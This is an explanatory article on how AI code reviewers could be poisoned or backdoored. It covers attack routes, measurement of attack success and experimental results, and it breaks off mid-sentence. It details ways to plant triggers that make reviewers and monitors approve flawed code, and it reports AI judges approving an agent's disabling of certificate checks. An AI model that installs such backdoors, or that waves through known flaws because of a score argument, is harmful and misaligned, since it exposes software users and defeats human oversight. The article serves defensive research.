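# Poisoned training data and AI code reviewers

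## What an AI code reviewer does and what poisoning one means

An AI code reviewer is a model, usually a large language model, that reads a proposed change to a program and approves it, rejects it or flags problems in it. Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data to change what the trained model does. A poisoned code reviewer approves certain flawed code because someone planted examples that trained it to do so. Research on data poisoning is older than language models that review code, but it has applied more directly to code review since 2026, when GitHub, the largest site for hosting and sharing code, began to let an AI approval count towards accepting a change.

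### From submission to merge

A developer, or a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits code on its own), edits a copy of a project and opens a pull request, which is a request to merge the edits into the shared code. The pull request shows a diff, which lists the lines removed and added. Automated tests run, and reviewers read the diff, comment on it and give a verdict. Many projects require approval from one or two reviewers before anyone can merge a change. After the merge, the new code goes out with the next release, and everyone who runs the software runs it.

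How much an AI reviewer's verdict counts in this process can depend on a project's settings. By default, GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, leaves what GitHub's documentation calls a "Comment" review, which does not count towards the required approvals, so a person still has to approve the change. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot submit an approval "that counts toward the repository's required-approvals rule", as GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is a public preview and is off by default. Administrators can limit it to particular file paths, and a new commit cancels Copilot's approval just as it would cancel a human reviewer's. In a project that requires only one approval and has turned the feature on, Copilot's approval can meet that requirement.

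Anthropic has a similar product, Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, dated its beta launch to the week of 24 November. One part of it uses a policy file in which a project sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the code, and where Claude may approve. Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Approvals*, gives the example of two people for billing code and one person for test files once an AI review has passed. It also lists ways a change can merge when only its author has looked at it. Claude can give the approval when GitHub requires a single one, and a change written by a bot can merge without any person having seen it when the policy requires no human approvals.

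Some companies go further and let software merge changes. Meta's RADAR automatically merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). GreenLight, a related open-source system, lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Anthropic's Claude Code team combines automated checks and AI reviews with human approval that depends on risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026).

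Sorting changes by risk limits what a poisoned reviewer could do, since it could give final approval only to changes that an earlier step had classed as routine. How much protection this gives depends on what does the sorting. In Claude Approvals, a rule can depend on a model's answer to a question such as how risky the change is, so a model's judgement can also determine whether a person reviews the change at all.

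### How much review has passed to AI

AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, or about 110 million, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that by March 2026 Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site, and over 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. In August it became able to review, without a person asking, pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026).

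Survey data also supports this. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a poll of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Forty-seven per cent said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, and only 14% said they had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the poll, so the figures warrant some caution.

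Counts from public repositories are lower and less precise. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents between January 2024 and April 2026 and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. They could only count reviewers that leave a recognisable signature, so the true figure may be higher. The number of AI-reviewed requests they found rose from fewer than a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

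*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) looked only at projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and found that AI review was much more common there. Of 33,596 pull requests by agents, 61% received no review, 23% were reviewed only by AI, and about 16% were reviewed by at least one human. AI-only review was also common for pull requests by humans. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, 53% of the reviewed human ones had a review from AI only.

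Poisoning is less of a concern for the large share of projects that do no review, because an attacker doesn't need to corrupt a reviewer that nobody uses. That share seems to be shrinking, however. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 34% of the repositories with agent-written pull requests merged all of them unreviewed in May 2025, and 13% did so in February 2026.

Code gets the least human review where volume is highest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. Among the accounts that submit the most, the share of pull requests formally reviewed by a second human dropped below 30%. However, weighting by contributor eliminated the gap between AI-assisted and other pull requests, so a few very busy accounts may explain much of it.

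All of these studies count reviews, not merges that relied on an AI approval alone, and the approval features on GitHub are newer than most of the data. The studies support saying that AI now does a large and growing share of code review, but it is much less clear how often its verdict is the only check that could stop a flaw from being released.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that mandatory human review of agent-written code is a dead end, because people approve code when it looks right and the tests pass, and the queue grows as fast as the agents write. It proposes that an agent's sign-off should be enough for the vast majority of changes, with humans reviewing only high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility. The security of a project that accepts this proposal depends partly on how its AI reviewer was trained.

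### Training, and two ways of being wrong

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's output resembles the examples in the training data. Developers generally train the model first on an enormous body of text, including public code, and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. For a reviewer, that dataset could consist of old code changes paired with the comments or verdicts people gave them. Monperrus describes CodeReviewer, trained on a large collection of diffs and review comments, and LLaMA-Reviewer, a general-purpose model adapted with a form of fine-tuning that needs little computation. Developers can also skip fine-tuning and simply instruct a general model to review code, in which case the reviewer inherits whatever that model learned.

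The model learns its standards from examples, so nobody has to write down a rule such as "reject code that stores passwords in plain text". Anyone who can influence the examples therefore has some influence over the standards.

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. It can approve flawed code, or it can flag sound code, which is a false alarm. The share of flawed code that it approves is its miss rate, also called the false negative rate. Either error is easy to avoid if the other is ignored, since a reviewer can simply approve everything or reject everything. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI agents, scores reviewers on two related quantities, coverage (whether the reviewer found the known issues) and precision (how many of its reported findings are real).

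Developers who get too many false alarms stop reading the comments, so vendors have good reason to limit how often their reviewers comment. GitHub says that "silence is better than noise", and Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews. Silent reviews are therefore common and would not by themselves make anyone suspicious, although a silent review is not yet an approval.

AI reviewers also miss many issues when no attacker is involved. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight leading models the diffs of 350 real pull requests and compared their findings with the issues human reviewers had raised. The models found between 15% and 31% of those issues. The test dates from March 2026, and newer models may well do better. The issues included much more than security flaws, so the result isn't a miss rate for vulnerabilities. Even so, anyone claiming that an attack made a reviewer miss things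 needs to compare the result with how much it missed before.

### What a backdoor is, and how to measure one

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger could be a word, a coding style or a topic.

Write f for the reviewer and x for a code change that contains a flaw, so that f(x) is the verdict. Let T be the operation of adding the trigger while leaving the flaw in place. T(x) is then the same flawed code carrying the trigger. The reviewer has a backdoor if, across many different flawed changes x:

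- f(x) is the verdict that a normally trained reviewer would give, which for a flaw it can recognise is "reject";
- f(T(x)) is "approve".

Both conditions are needed. A reviewer that approved everything would meet the second, but its owners would notice within days. The first condition hides the backdoor, because tests on flawed code without the trigger would show an ordinary miss rate. T must also leave the flaw in place, because if adding the trigger repaired the code, "approve" would be the right answer. The same definition applies to an AI monitor, a model that checks the output of another AI system, with "no alarm" in place of "approve".

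Real models do not behave so cleanly, and researchers therefore report rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The unpoisoned baseline is how often a model trained without the poison gives that same answer on the same inputs. Some invented numbers show how the two fit together:

| Share of flawed changes approved | Without the trigger, x | With the trigger, T(x) |
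|---|---|---|
| Reviewer trained without poison | 30% | 35% |
| Reviewer trained with poison | 31% | 92% |

The attack success rate here is 92% and the unpoisoned baseline is 35%, so the poison accounts for 57 percentage points. The two reviewers look the same in the left-hand column, so a buyer who compared them on ordinary flawed code would have no reason to prefer either.

The baseline has to be the unpoisoned model's approval rate on the same triggered inputs, not the 30%, because the trigger may affect that model too. If the trigger were a particularly tidy coding style, for example, any reviewer might become slightly more lenient, and the poisoning wouldn't be the cause. The baseline matters a great deal when the reviewer is weak. If the unpoisoned model had approved 88% of the triggered changes, an attack success rate of 92% would mean the poisoning had little effect. A success rate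 published without a baseline is therefore hard to interpret.

Triggerless poisoning does not use T. The attacker chooses a kind of ordinary input, such as changes that touch a particular software library, and wants the reviewer to approve flawed code of that kind as it stands. The effect is similarly measured by comparing how often a poisoned model and an unpoisoned one approve flawed changes of that kind. The defender's problem is somewhat different because the code contains no odd feature to look for.

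### Wrong approvals that are not poisoning

It is hard to tell from a bad approval alone what caused it. Most bad approvals probably come from an unintentional blind spot, where the model never learned to recognise the flaw. Monperrus, though confident in agents, grants that a human who is unsure will usually say so, while a language model "may silently produce an approval". He also accepts that models from one family may share blind spots when they both write and review the code. That arrangement is common. In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, 208,145 agent-written pull requests had a review from the same product that wrote them, against 45,269 with a review from a different one. A product can switch its underlying model, so these counts are only a rough guide to shared blind spots.

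Monperrus proposes running several independent reviewers, ideally built on different models, and requiring them to agree. This is a sensible defense against blind spots, but it helps against poisoning only to the extent that the models did not learn from the same poisoned source.

A second cause is vulnerable code in the training data. Models learn from public code, which is full of mistakes. Monperrus cites research by Pearce and colleagues in which Copilot produced known types of security weakness at non-trivial rates when writing code. A reviewer with the same training may come to treat those patterns as normal. As with poisoning, the fault lies in the training data, but nobody put it there to influence the model.

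Manipulation at review time influences the reviewer through the text around a code change, without altering the model. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight review agents on 1,062 pull requests that reintroduced known vulnerabilities under misleading descriptions, and found the agents susceptible.

### A hard case

Suppose an AI code reviewer always approves changes that use one outdated encryption call, even when the call protects something important. The call was standard fifteen years ago and still appears in thousands of places in public code, but attackers can now break it. Does the reviewer have a backdoor?

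A reviewer that approves code whenever it contains a particular call does not have a backdoor, by the formal definition, if the call is itself the flaw. Removing the call leaves no flawed code for the reviewer to reject, so there is no pair x and T(x) in which the same flaw gets two different verdicts. This isn't poisoning either, because nobody planted the examples, so it belongs with vulnerable code absorbed by accident.

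If somebody had published many of those examples on purpose, hoping that AI reviewers would learn to approve the outdated call, this would be triggerless poisoning, even if the reviewer behaved identically on every input. No test of the model could then distinguish the two cases. That would require provenance, a verifiable record of where the data came from and who changed it. The distinction may make little immediate difference to the project using the reviewer, because a simple rule that searches for the outdated call would stop the flaw in both cases. But it matters to anyone who wants to know whether an adversary is at work and what else the adversary may have planted.

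A reviewer does have a backdoor if it generally catches missing password checks but lets them through whenever the outdated call appears somewhere in the same change. The call is separate from the flaw, and adding it to a flawed change x produces a change T(x) that gets a different verdict. The reviewer might have acquired this backdoor through a coincidence in the data, without anyone intending it. "Backdoor" describes a model's behavior and "poisoning" describes how the model acquired it, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

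### The argument in five premises

Poisoned code reviewers are worth worrying about only if five conditions all hold, so a defender who can reliably break one of them is safe from the attack. The conditions affect one another. For instance, if an attack needs only a handful of examples, the attacker can insert them more easily and the defender has less to find.

1. **People rely on the reviewer's approval.** The approval must let through code that a person or another check would otherwise have stopped. This is true today of projects that let an AI approval satisfy the merge rule with no human review behind it. It is less true where two people also read every change, though they may read less carefully once an AI has approved.
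2. **Hostile data can get in.** The attacker needs a route into the public text, the fine-tuning data or some other material that shapes the model.
3. **A feasible amount of it installs a conditional approval.** With a quantity of data that an outsider could realistically place, the attack success rate has to end up well above the unpoisoned baseline while the reviewer behaves normally on everything else.
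4. **The effect lasts.** It must survive any later training and still be there on the day the flawed change arrives.
5. **Defenders do not reliably find it.** The poison has to escape those who inspect the data and those who test the finished model.

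## How an attacker's data can reach a reviewer's training

An attacker's data can change a reviewer only if the reviewer trains on it. Depending on the route, an attacker may control the inputs (the code and text the model reads in training), the labels (the verdicts attached to them) or the weights (the model's parameters). An attacker who controls only inputs needs a developer to collect them. With control of the weights, the attacker can skip the training data and supply a model that already contains a backdoor.

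### Public code and web text

Most of a large model's training text comes from people its developer has never met. Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could get examples into a dataset, and studied what happened next. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption.

The researchers began with ten popular image datasets. Because of storage costs and copyright, the maintainers usually publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, often years later. By then, some of the domains on the list have expired, and anyone can buy them and change what they serve. The captions don't change, so the buyer controls the inputs but not the labels. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images.

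The researchers bought several of the domains that had hosted the datasets' images, served no images and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded the datasets. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of it, and trained a model on that copy. The attack changed how the model classified a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

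Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because model developers train on periodic snapshots of the site taken on a predictable schedule. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues proposed a defence for each problem. Maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of every file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Users can then discard any file that has changed since the maintainer saw it, though they will also lose files with harmless changes, such as an image that its owner has resized. For snapshots, the curator can collect pages in random order, or wait to include each edit until moderators have had time to reverse it.

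Six of the ten datasets have since adopted the recommended integrity checks, according to Carlini and colleagues, but three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes. Two older face datasets had hashes, but nearly all the third-party download tools ignored them. Hashes also don't protect against material that was already malicious when the maintainer first collected it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, still treats the problem as unsolved and advises organisations to assume that any large dataset may contain adversarial content.

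Wikipedia is only a small part of what models read, however, and developers now filter web text heavily before training on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would get through. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages, and they simulated the posting on stored copies of pages so that no real site was affected. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

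- 3.4% of the pages they sampled had a comment section they could detect.
- 71.9% of comments survived when software extracted the plain text from the page.
- 5.5% of the pages that got that far survived the filters for format, language and quality.

The product is about 0.13%. That is low for any single page, but 0.13% of a web crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Earlier research found that 250 poisoned pages are enough for a simple backdoor. To get that many into the final data, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Advertisements also put outsiders' content on other people's pages, but they didn't work at all because the crawler doesn't extract their text. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the simulations,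 this removed unnatural strings but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

This is a much better estimate than "anyone can post on the internet", but it is for English prose. The filters reject pages with too many symbols or too little recognisable English, so a page that is mostly code might well fail them. Code generally reaches pretraining through copies of public repositories instead, so the 0.13% figure doesn't necessarily apply to it.

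Anyone can open an account and publish code in a public repository. Pretraining has no separate labels, but where the collected text includes discussions of code changes, the verdicts in it come from whoever took part. Influencing the model is harder, because developers can remove duplicates, leave out obscure projects and filter for quality, and the attacker rarely knows which rules a particular developer uses. Any poisoned data that remains is a tiny part of the corpus, and the developer then trains the model further on other material.

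### Labelled vulnerability datasets and hired annotators

A developer training a specialised reviewer needs examples of flawed and sound code, each correctly labelled. One common way to get them is to collect changes that fixed known vulnerabilities, then label the code before each fix as vulnerable and the code after it as safe. Another is to pay people to read and label code.

Whoever publishes such a dataset controls both inputs and labels, while an annotator usually controls only the labels on the examples assigned to them. That may still be enough to plant a backdoor. Label-only backdoors, in which the attacker changes some of the labels and leaves every input untouched, are an established research subject. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), which covers how to audit training labels for these backdoors, cites *Label Poisoning Is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh,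 2023).

The standard protection is to give the same example to several annotators and compare their answers, and to mix in examples whose correct label the developer already knows. These checks work well against careless annotators but less well against someone who is accurate nearly all the time and wrong only on a narrow kind of case, particularly if few examples of that kind go to a second annotator. Vulnerability labels are also hard to check. Experts can disagree about whether code is exploitable, and automatic labelling produces many accidental errors, so a wrong label is not in itself suspicious. With a record of who assigned each label, the developer could at least see whether the mistakes on one kind of flaw came from one person.

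BadJudge, an experiment on models that grade text, includes a malicious annotator among its attackers. The risk that such an annotator poses to a real code reviewer is hard to judge because it depends on how the developer hires and checks annotators, which companies seldom describe.

### Downloaded models and adapters

Many organisations would build a reviewer by downloading an open-weight model, perhaps with an adapter made by someone else, and fine-tuning it on their own code. If the download already contains a backdoor, even inspecting every line of their own data would not reveal it.

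*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists this as a supply-chain attack, in which fine-tuned models with trigger-activated behaviour spread through hubs such as Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The attacker controls the weights and needs no access to the victim, who only has to choose to use the model.

The best-developed defences on these hubs protect against model files that run malicious code when opened. Attackers have uploaded such files, and the hubs responded with scanners and with safetensors, a file format designed so that loading a model does not execute code. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that these measures deal only with what happens when the file loads. A learned behaviour is stored in the model's weights, so a file can pass every scan and still contain a model that approves certain flawed code.

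Boisvert, Puri and Drouin, in *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, tested this route on AI agents that use tools and browse the web. When they fine-tuned a backdoored model on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would, the backdoor survived. In a separate test, they poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning examples, and the agent leaked confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. The backdoored agents also did better than before on ordinary tasks, so a developer who compared models by their scores might have picked the compromised one. Buyers of code reviewers would face the same problem because they compare scores too, although leaking data is a different behaviour from approving bad code.

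Microsoft has since applied the same concern to coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, which is called remote code execution. It covers attacks on post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers adapt a model to a job. Because it concerns agents that act rather than reviewers that give verdicts, it is better evidence that attackers can use these two entry points than that a poisoned reviewer would wrongly approve code.

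An attacker with access to a model's weights may not need any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, was enough to give a capable agent a hidden behaviour. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Because this backdoor doesn't come from poisoned data, even a perfect record of the training data would not reveal it. A record of who changed the weights might reveal it. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous edits.

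### Retraining on newly collected cases

Attackers and programming habits change, so a developer may want to retrain a reviewer regularly on code whose flaws it recently missed. Outsiders wrote some of that code, so they can influence the training inputs, though the developer normally decides the labels. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that poisoning 1% of the training set of a retrained safety filter, a model that blocks harmful requests, produced miss rates of up to 96%.

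The problem also arises when a developer collects examples by recording an AI agent at work. Boisvert and colleagues considered an attacker who controls one of the websites the agent visits. The agent finishes its task but also does something harmful along the way, and a developer who checks only for success keeps the recording.

Developers have more control here than over the open web. They can have a person read each new case before it enters the training set, record who supplied it, and limit how much any one source contributes. Before releasing a new version of the reviewer, they can also compare it with the previous one on a fixed set of flawed changes. That comparison would catch a general decline but miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test set.

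### Poisoned benchmarks for agents that rewrite themselves

Some coding agents improve without any change to the underlying model's weights. They attempt a benchmark (a set of scored test tasks), examine their failures, and rewrite their own instructions or tools before trying again. For these agents, the benchmark serves the same purpose as training data.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (September 2026), Roesner and Kohno asked whether a hostile benchmark could corrupt this process. The attacker in their study controls only the benchmark, for example by publishing one that a victim later adopts. They tested three agents from the research literature: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents.

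The security flaw in their main experiment was a missing certificate check. When a program connects to a website over HTTPS, it normally verifies a certificate to confirm it has reached the right server. Without that check, an attacker on the network can impersonate the site. The agents could pass the poisoned tasks only by writing code with the check turned off. The researchers then gave each evolved agent ten ordinary tasks that offered no reason to turn the check off, and ran each task three times.

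In every poisoned run of SICA and Hyperagents, all 30 solutions left out the check. This was true of SICA with both Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparison runs on clean benchmarks produced no vulnerable solutions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to attack. It is prompted internally to seek general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks, and in preliminary experiments the unmodified agent never built the kind of tool the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno changed that prompt, which their imagined attacker could not have done. Even then, the outcome depended on the model. With Qwen3.5-397B, all 30 solutions were vulnerable in both runs. With gpt-oss-120b, the agent built an unsafe tool in one run but never used it, and with Sonnet 4.5 it built only tools safe by default. Neither of these two models produced any vulnerable solutions. Since the attack failed with Sonnet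 4.5 in this agent but succeeded with it in the other two, the agent's design seems to matter as much as the model, though the study did not isolate the cause.

Other flaws worked less well. The researchers started with five types and dropped most of them after early tests. A later attempt, in which the agents learned to skip the signature check on login tokens, affected between 15 and 43 of 48 solutions, depending on the agent.

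They also tested whether more self-improvement would clean up a contaminated agent. The table gives the number of vulnerable solutions out of 30.

| Agent | After the poisoned benchmark | After a further clean benchmark | After a general security benchmark | After a benchmark built to counter this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (changed prompt) | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA with Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
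| Hyperagents | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Clean tasks had almost no effect, which makes sense because code without the check still works on an ordinary website and loses no points. The general security benchmark also failed, even though the researchers added a certificate task to it. Only tasks written by someone who already knew about the poison made a large difference, and only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction entirely.

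The finding most relevant to code review is that SICA's own AI reviewers let the bad instructions through, even though no one had poisoned them. A committee of three model-based judges reviews every change that SICA proposes to itself. In the Qwen runs, all three approved turning the check off everywhere, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the Sonnet run, the part of the agent that proposes changes described the behaviour as a "security anti-pattern" and suggested a milder rule. The committee's feedback was to simplify the guidance, and the unsafe version survived.

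Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth judge, a security reviewer told to veto anything that raised a security issue. In the first round it approved the unsafe change, reasoning that the setting was only a test and that strict checking would make the agent fail. Half of the solutions to the ordinary tasks were then vulnerable. In the next round the reviewer objected that the proposal gave up security for a better score, and every solution after that was safe. This single experiment with one model suggests that a dedicated security reviewer can help, but also that an AI reviewer will sometimes accept a bad argument for a flaw it has recognised. The researchers suggest a veto that the system enforces regardless of the benchmark score.

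The benchmarks in these experiments consisted entirely of poisoned tasks. It is probably more realistic that an attacker would hide a few such tasks in a large, respectable benchmark, but whether that would have the same effect is an open question.

### Cases outside the laboratory

None of these studies or the recent incident reports below describes a confirmed case of someone poisoning an AI code reviewer in the wild. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used their expired-domain attack. In one dataset, they found a single domain that fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* that Microsoft has not seen its neuron-editing technique in use either.

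This is weak evidence that poisoning has never happened, because a successful backdoor would look like an ordinary missed bug, and as far as is publicly known, few organisations trace a bad approval back to the reviewer's training data. But a simpler explanation is that attackers have had easier options.

Several incidents in 2026 involved the same kinds of software but no training data. In March, attackers put credential-stealing malware into official releases of Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner, according to Microsoft. In June, the security company StepSecurity reported, someone used a compromised contributor account to plant configuration files in one of Microsoft's own repositories that ran code when a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool. In November, two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package contained ordinary malware that stole login credentials when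 Python started, according to Kovacs (2026). The article's title, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, uses "poisoned" to refer to this malware, not to training data.

Attackers can therefore take control of trusted release channels, which is more access than most poisoning routes require. Those who did so used that access to steal credentials, which are useful immediately. Poisoning a reviewer is slower and less certain to work, so an attacker would need a good reason to prefer it, such as a well-defended target or a wish to stay hidden for a long time.

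### The routes ranked by access

The list below runs from the least access to the most. The order is a judgement based on the studies above, and the middle positions could change depending on the developer's practices.

| Access the attacker needs | Route | What the attacker then controls |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary internet account, or a small sum for an expired domain | Public code and web text | Some inputs, usually without knowing whether a developer will use them |
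| A way to get cases into the developer's collection | Retraining on new cases | Some inputs, while the developer normally sets the labels |
| A published resource that the developer decides to adopt | Labelled datasets and benchmarks; downloaded models and adapters | Inputs and labels, or the weights |
| A job or contract with the developer or its supplier | Hired annotation | Labels on the assigned examples |
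| Control of a trusted publisher's account, or write access to the training system | Any of the above | Potentially everything |

Attackers with more access usually have more control, and in BadJudge, attacks became more severe as the attacker's access grew. Downloaded models are the exception, because anyone can upload one and whoever made it controls every weight. The attacker's main obstacle is persuading a developer to choose the model. Developers can restrict themselves to models with clear provenance, but they have no comparable control over what strangers publish on the web.

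## Experiments on models that judge code or text

The published experiments closest to a poisoned code reviewer use two simpler kinds of model that also give verdicts. A defect detector labels a single function as flawed or sound. A language model used as a judge scores a piece of text.

### Backdoors in defect detectors

Researchers usually build a defect detector by fine-tuning a small code model on thousands of labelled functions. If an attacker backdoors the detector, the attack success rate is the detector's miss rate on defective functions that contain the trigger.

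*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) began this line of research with a different task, predicting a function's name from its body. The trigger was dead code, which has no effect when the program runs. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the models predicted the attacker's chosen name for 93.6% to 99.9% of functions containing the trigger. An unpoisoned model would hardly ever produce that exact name by accident, so the poison accounts for nearly all of these predictions.

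Making a model modify its answer was much harder than making it replace the answer with a chosen name. Adding one word to the correct name worked less than 70% of the time, even with 10% of the data poisoned. A reviewer's "approve" is a fixed answer, like the chosen name, which suggests it would be relatively easy to install. But unpoisoned reviewers also approve code often, so it is harder to measure whether the poisoning worked.

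Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, attacked defect detectors, models that find duplicated code, and models that repair bugs. With 2% of the data poisoned, the attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time on average across the three tasks. The models ranged from older neural networks to CodeBERT, a small model pretrained on code, which is still the model most often tested in this field.

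These early triggers were easy to spot. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a trigger that varied between examples. Three people who searched for the poisoned examples found only 4.45% of them, compared with 100% and 88.89% for two older kinds of trigger. Yang and colleagues tested models that name and summarise functions, not defect detectors.

*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, December 2025) describes an attack that rewrites existing code in an unusual style, without inserting anything or changing what the code does, so the trigger looks like a programmer's habit. On a CodeBERT defect detector, the attack success rate was 70.5% with 1% of the data poisoned, 93.2% with 5% and 95.5% with 10%. A dead-code trigger reached 99.8% with 1% poisoned, so the disguised trigger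 needs more poisoned data to approach that rate. Ye and colleagues also ran the 2023 attack on the same detector, and it reached 88.4% with 1% poisoned.

These detectors labelled only 59% to 64% of functions correctly in Ye and colleagues' experiments, on a dataset where always choosing the more common label would be right about 54% of the time. Yet Ye and colleagues report an attack success rate of zero for the unpoisoned versions of two of the three models tested. A detector that is right 61% of the time would have to flag most of the sound code to catch every flawed function. They may have counted only flawed functions that the detector would otherwise have caught, which would make the baseline zero by definition. If so, their success rates are not comparable with those of researchers who count every flawed function.

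### What 21 poisoned functions did

In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (October 2026), Lee, Tsai and colleagues studied defect detection, clone detection (finding pairs of functions that do the same thing) and the repair of buggy code. CodeBERT was the main model for each task. For defect detection, they trained it on 21,854 functions in C and C++. To measure the baseline for each kind of trigger, they ran an unpoisoned detector on the same triggered functions as the poisoned one.

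The experiments used five kinds of trigger from earlier research, none of which changes what the code does. Three insert dead code: a fixed condition, a fixed assertion, or a statement that varies between examples. The fourth renames something in the code, and the fifth replaces a number with an expression of equal value.

At the lowest level of poisoning, 0.1% of the training set, the attacker could alter 21 functions. The table gives the results for defect detection. The last column, calculated from Lee and colleagues' figures, shows the net drop in triggered flaws caught after poisoning, as a share of those the unpoisoned detector caught.

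| Trigger | Unpoisoned baseline | Attack success rate | Difference in points | Share of catches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code, fixed condition | 56.7% | 70.7% | 14.0 | 32% |
| Dead code, varying statement | 55.8% | 73.9% | 18.1 | 41% |
| Dead code, fixed assertion | 50.8% | 61.1% | 10.3 | 21% |
| Renaming | 63.4% | 92.8% | 29.4 | 80% |
| Number replaced by an expression | 58.1% | 61.3% | 3.2 | 8% |

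Each poisoned figure is an average of three training runs, with standard deviations between 2.4 and 6.3 points. The renaming result is clearly more than noise, but the last row isn't convincing because its gain of 3.2 points is smaller than its standard deviation of 4.5.

Twenty-one functions is few enough that a contributor to a public dataset could plausibly supply them. But each poisoned function is flawed and labeled as sound, so the attacker has to control the labels as well as the code. Posting code on the open web wouldn't normally be enough.

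The attack's success also depends heavily on which functions the attacker poisons. When Lee and colleagues picked the 21 functions (0.1% of the data) at random, as earlier attacks did, the first two triggers gained only 3.9 and 2.4 points over the baseline, although renaming still reached 89%. The choice of functions mattered much less when 0.5% of the data, or 109 functions, was poisoned, because random choice then gave attack success rates of at least 84% for every trigger. A defender who could limit the planted examples to a couple of dozen would therefore make the attack considerably less reliable for some triggers.

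The poisoned detectors' average accuracy on unaltered functions stayed within 0.6 points of the unpoisoned detector's 63.1%, so these scores would have given the detector's owner no reason to suspect poisoning.

### Why the raw success rate misleads

A success rate on its own can overstate the effect of the poison, as the first row of the table shows. If an attacker submits 1,000 flawed functions, each carrying the fixed-condition trigger, the poisoned detector passes 707 of them. The unpoisoned detector passes 567 of the same functions because it is bad at finding flaws, so the poison accounts for only the other 140.

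Write s for the attack success rate and b for the unpoisoned baseline. The effect of the poison is then

s − b = 70.7 − 56.7 = 14.0 percentage points.

This difference has a ceiling. A detector that already passes 56.7% of flawed code can get worse by at most 43.3 points, so even a perfect backdoor would look modest. To allow for that, one can divide by the flaws the unpoisoned detector would have caught:

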